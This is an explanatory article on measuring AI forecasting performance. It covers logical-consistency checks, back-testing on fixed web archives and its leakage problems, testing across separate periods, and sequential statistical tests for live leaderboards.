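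They used ten logical rules. The simplest is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add to 100%. Another is that the probability of *P*, multiplied by the probability of *Q* if *P* happens, must equal the probability that both happen. To measure how badly a set of forecasts breaks a rule, they treated the probabilities as prices and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. A model that gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% offers a sure profit of about 0.01, which they counted as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed this check on 58% of the questions from forecasting platforms.

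The study covered eight language models from 2024, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. It compared their contradictions with their Brier scores on 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
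|---|---|---|
| *P*, and *Q* if *P* happens | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Some rules predicted accuracy well and others hardly at all. Together they predicted it only slightly better than MMLU, a benchmark unrelated to forecasting. A second way of measuring contradictions gave higher correlations for the ten rules together, 0.85 and 0.66. But with at most about 16 forecasters, a correlation of 0.66 would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.9, even if the forecasters were independent. The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations for individual rules, so it is probably partly due to luck.

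Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation may arise because stronger models are better at both tasks. Their experiment supports this explanation. They built a version of GPT-4o mini that adjusted its forecasts to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules it was adjusted for, but its accuracy didn't reliably improve. A developer could therefore raise a consistency score without improving the forecasts. For example, a program that answers 50% to every question always gives consistent forecasts for an event and its opposite, even though those forecasts provide no information about which will happen.

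Consistency checks are most useful for questions that nobody can score yet. The same study includes 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve in 2028. A model that does badly on them has a problem its developer can fix now. Good results are much weaker evidence, because a consistent forecast can still be wrong.

### Replaying the past with a fixed archive

Back-testing provides all the outcomes at once and lets a developer run the old and new versions of a bot on the same questions. FutureSearch points out that in a live tournament, nobody can go back and run last quarter with the old prompt. The company's *Bench to the Future* series, introduced by Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025), gives agents questions that have already resolved and a fixed collection of web pages for researching them.

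The series has grown quickly. The second edition has 1,417 questions and 15 million documents. The FutureSearch leaderboard for the third edition covers 2,386 questions, while Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a set of 1,907. FutureSearch's own agent ranks first on the leaderboard, with a score of 0.116 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.123).

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second edition can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score. With 1,417 independent questions and 80% power, the standard deviation of the score differences would have to be about 0.054 or less. That is plausible for two versions of the same agent, whose forecasts are usually similar. If the standard deviation is 0.10, roughly the value for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, the smallest detectable difference is 0.0074.

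The archive prevents one kind of leak if organisers save its pages before the outcome is known. Searches restricted by date can still reveal the outcome, because websites update old pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated January but highlighted the prize, which was announced in October.

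A search engine can still leak information through how it ranks old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. An archive with a modern search tool could have the same problem.

Restricting a model to an archive also doesn't remove what it learned in training. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023. When they told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, November 15, for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They caution that it may have guessed, because newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit. The only certain limit on a model's training knowledge is its release date, and a back-test on later events must wait for new outcomes, much as a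 live test does.

A small leak is enough to distort the results of a test this precise. If a system normally has a Brier score of 0.12, remembering the outcome of one question in thirty would improve its average by 0.004, the difference the second edition can supposedly detect. Adding questions doesn't help, because the advantage from remembered answers stays the same while the standard error shrinks.

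Fixed archives also limit an agent's research. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) objects that agents can't reach relevant evidence outside the collection. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* makes a similar complaint about restricted tools. Testing on an archive could therefore underrate a bot whose main strength is finding obscure sources.

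*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* introduces FABench, which can generate new questions for any forecast date, so its questions can stay newer than models' training data. With its current 287 questions and a standard deviation of 0.10, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.017 or more.

Most of these tests give each question a single forecast date. *FutureSim* (2026) instead replays the news in order, so an agent can revise its forecasts as events unfold. Its 330 questions all resolved between January 1 and March 28, 2026, so a single shock in that quarter could affect many of them.

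### Testing in several separate periods

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing in separate periods and stress that the forecast dates must change as well as the resolution dates. A bot that answers all its questions in September 2024 could base every forecast for 2025 and 2026 on the same guess about the presidential election.

Separate periods make gambling much less attractive. In the example with the hidden coin, a gambler who guesses right beats the honest forecaster's log score by about 0.06 per flip, and one who guesses wrong loses by about 0.17. Over one long series of flips, the gambler finishes ahead half the time. Over three such series, each with its own hidden coin, one wrong guess loses more than two right guesses gain, so the gambler finishes ahead only by guessing right all three times, which happens one time in eight. If dozens of gamblers enter, however, one of them may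 well finish ahead.

A handful of periods gives an imprecise estimate of how much results vary between periods. If an organiser treats each of four periods as one observation, the average difference must be at least 3.18 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided *t*-test, instead of the usual 1.96. A small real advantage will often fail this test even if every period contains thousands of questions.

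Back-testing can add past periods, but only those after the end of a model's training data are safe to use. If the data end in March and the test takes place in October, only two full quarters are usable. Paleka and colleagues note that the gap between the end of training and release has been getting shorter, which leaves even less time. Live testing over four quarters takes a year, and by then most of the original systems will be obsolete.

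Metaculus's tournament series comes closest to this design. It compares bots and professionals on new questions in different seasons, but the bots change between tournaments. Keeping a few bots unchanged, as Metaculus did with its simple GPT-4o bot, helps distinguish real progress from a quarter with easier questions.

### When people check the leaderboard every night

Ordinary significance tests assume that someone chooses the number of questions in advance and looks at the result once. A live leaderboard changes whenever questions resolve. If a developer checks it every night and announces a win as soon as the lead is significant, each check adds another chance of mistaking luck for a real difference in skill.

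Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated the effect of stopping early with two equally good forecasters and 600 questions. They used a one-sided *t*-test, which should find a false winner 5% of the time. When they allowed the test to stop early, after 150, 300 or 450 questions, the rate rose to 12%. With unlimited questions and a test after each one, a false winner would be certain to appear eventually.

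Their remedy treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose that an established bot says 50% and a challenger says 70%. With the Brier score, the challenger has the edge only if the true probability is above 60%, halfway between them. A gambler who starts with $1 and backs the challenger multiplies the money by 0.7 ÷ 0.6 = 1.17 if the event happens and by 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 if it doesn't. At a true probability of 60%, the average multiplier is

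0.6 × 1.17 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1,

so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. At a lower probability, the gambler expects a loss.

The gambler reinvests everything on each new question. If the challenger is never the better forecaster, the chance that the money *ever* reaches $20 is at most one in twenty, no matter how often anyone checks the total. Statisticians call the amount of money an e-value, and an e-value of 20 corresponds to significance at the 5% level.

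This protection reduces power somewhat. If the true probability is always 70%, an ordinary one-sided test needs about 130 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the challenger's advantage, while the gambler needs about 200 for the same chance of reaching $20. But the gambler can stop on reaching $20, which takes about 140 questions on average. These figures assume that the gambler bets on the correct probability. With a poor guess, the money would grow more slowly.

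Choe and Ramdas (*Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, 2021) use a similar idea to construct a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, recalculated after each outcome, with a 95% chance that *every* interval contains the true average difference up to that point. These intervals have to be wider than ordinary ones. Under one of their formulas, each extends at least 3.0 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with the usual 1.96. Matching the width of an ordinary interval takes about 2.4 times as many questions.

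One test of the method compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds had the better average Brier score, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027, and it took roughly 10,000 games to establish that they were ahead. A benchmark will need a similar number of independent questions to detect differences this small while allowing daily checks.

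The two methods test different claims. A high e-value in Henzi and Ziegel's test is evidence against the claim that the established forecaster is at least as good on *every* occasion. With enough data, the test would detect the advantage of a forecaster who is slightly better every seventh day but much worse on the others, an example Choe and Ramdas give. Their own method compares average performance, so it is better suited to leaderboards, which rank forecasters by their averages.

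Either method is harder to apply to a live benchmark than to baseball, where each game ends before the next day's games begin. ForecastBench issues hundreds of questions at once, and many depend on the same events. The safest approach is to treat each round's average as a single observation, which leaves only 26 observations a year.

The rounds also overlap. With a new round every two weeks and questions that last 90 days, about seven rounds are open at any time. Henzi and Ziegel handle this by splitting the data into separate series and averaging their e-values. Two years of results would give seven series of only seven or eight rounds each, which leaves each e-value little time to grow. In their simulations, e-values lost more power than a standard test when forecasts were made two or three steps ahead instead of one.

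Choe and Ramdas's main method requires scores with a fixed best and worst value, so it works with the Brier score but not with an ordinary log score, for which they offer a modified version.

*Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends these methods from two forecasters to many. The method keeps a list of the models that the data have not yet shown to be inferior, rather than naming a winner, and the list remains valid however often people check it. On a leaderboard where the top systems are close together, the list could stay long for months.

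An organiser can avoid the loss of power by announcing a date for one official comparison and ignoring the standings until then. Metaculus does much the same when it compares its bot team with the Pros at the end of a tournament. Readers can still follow the daily rankings, but only the official comparison counts as a result.
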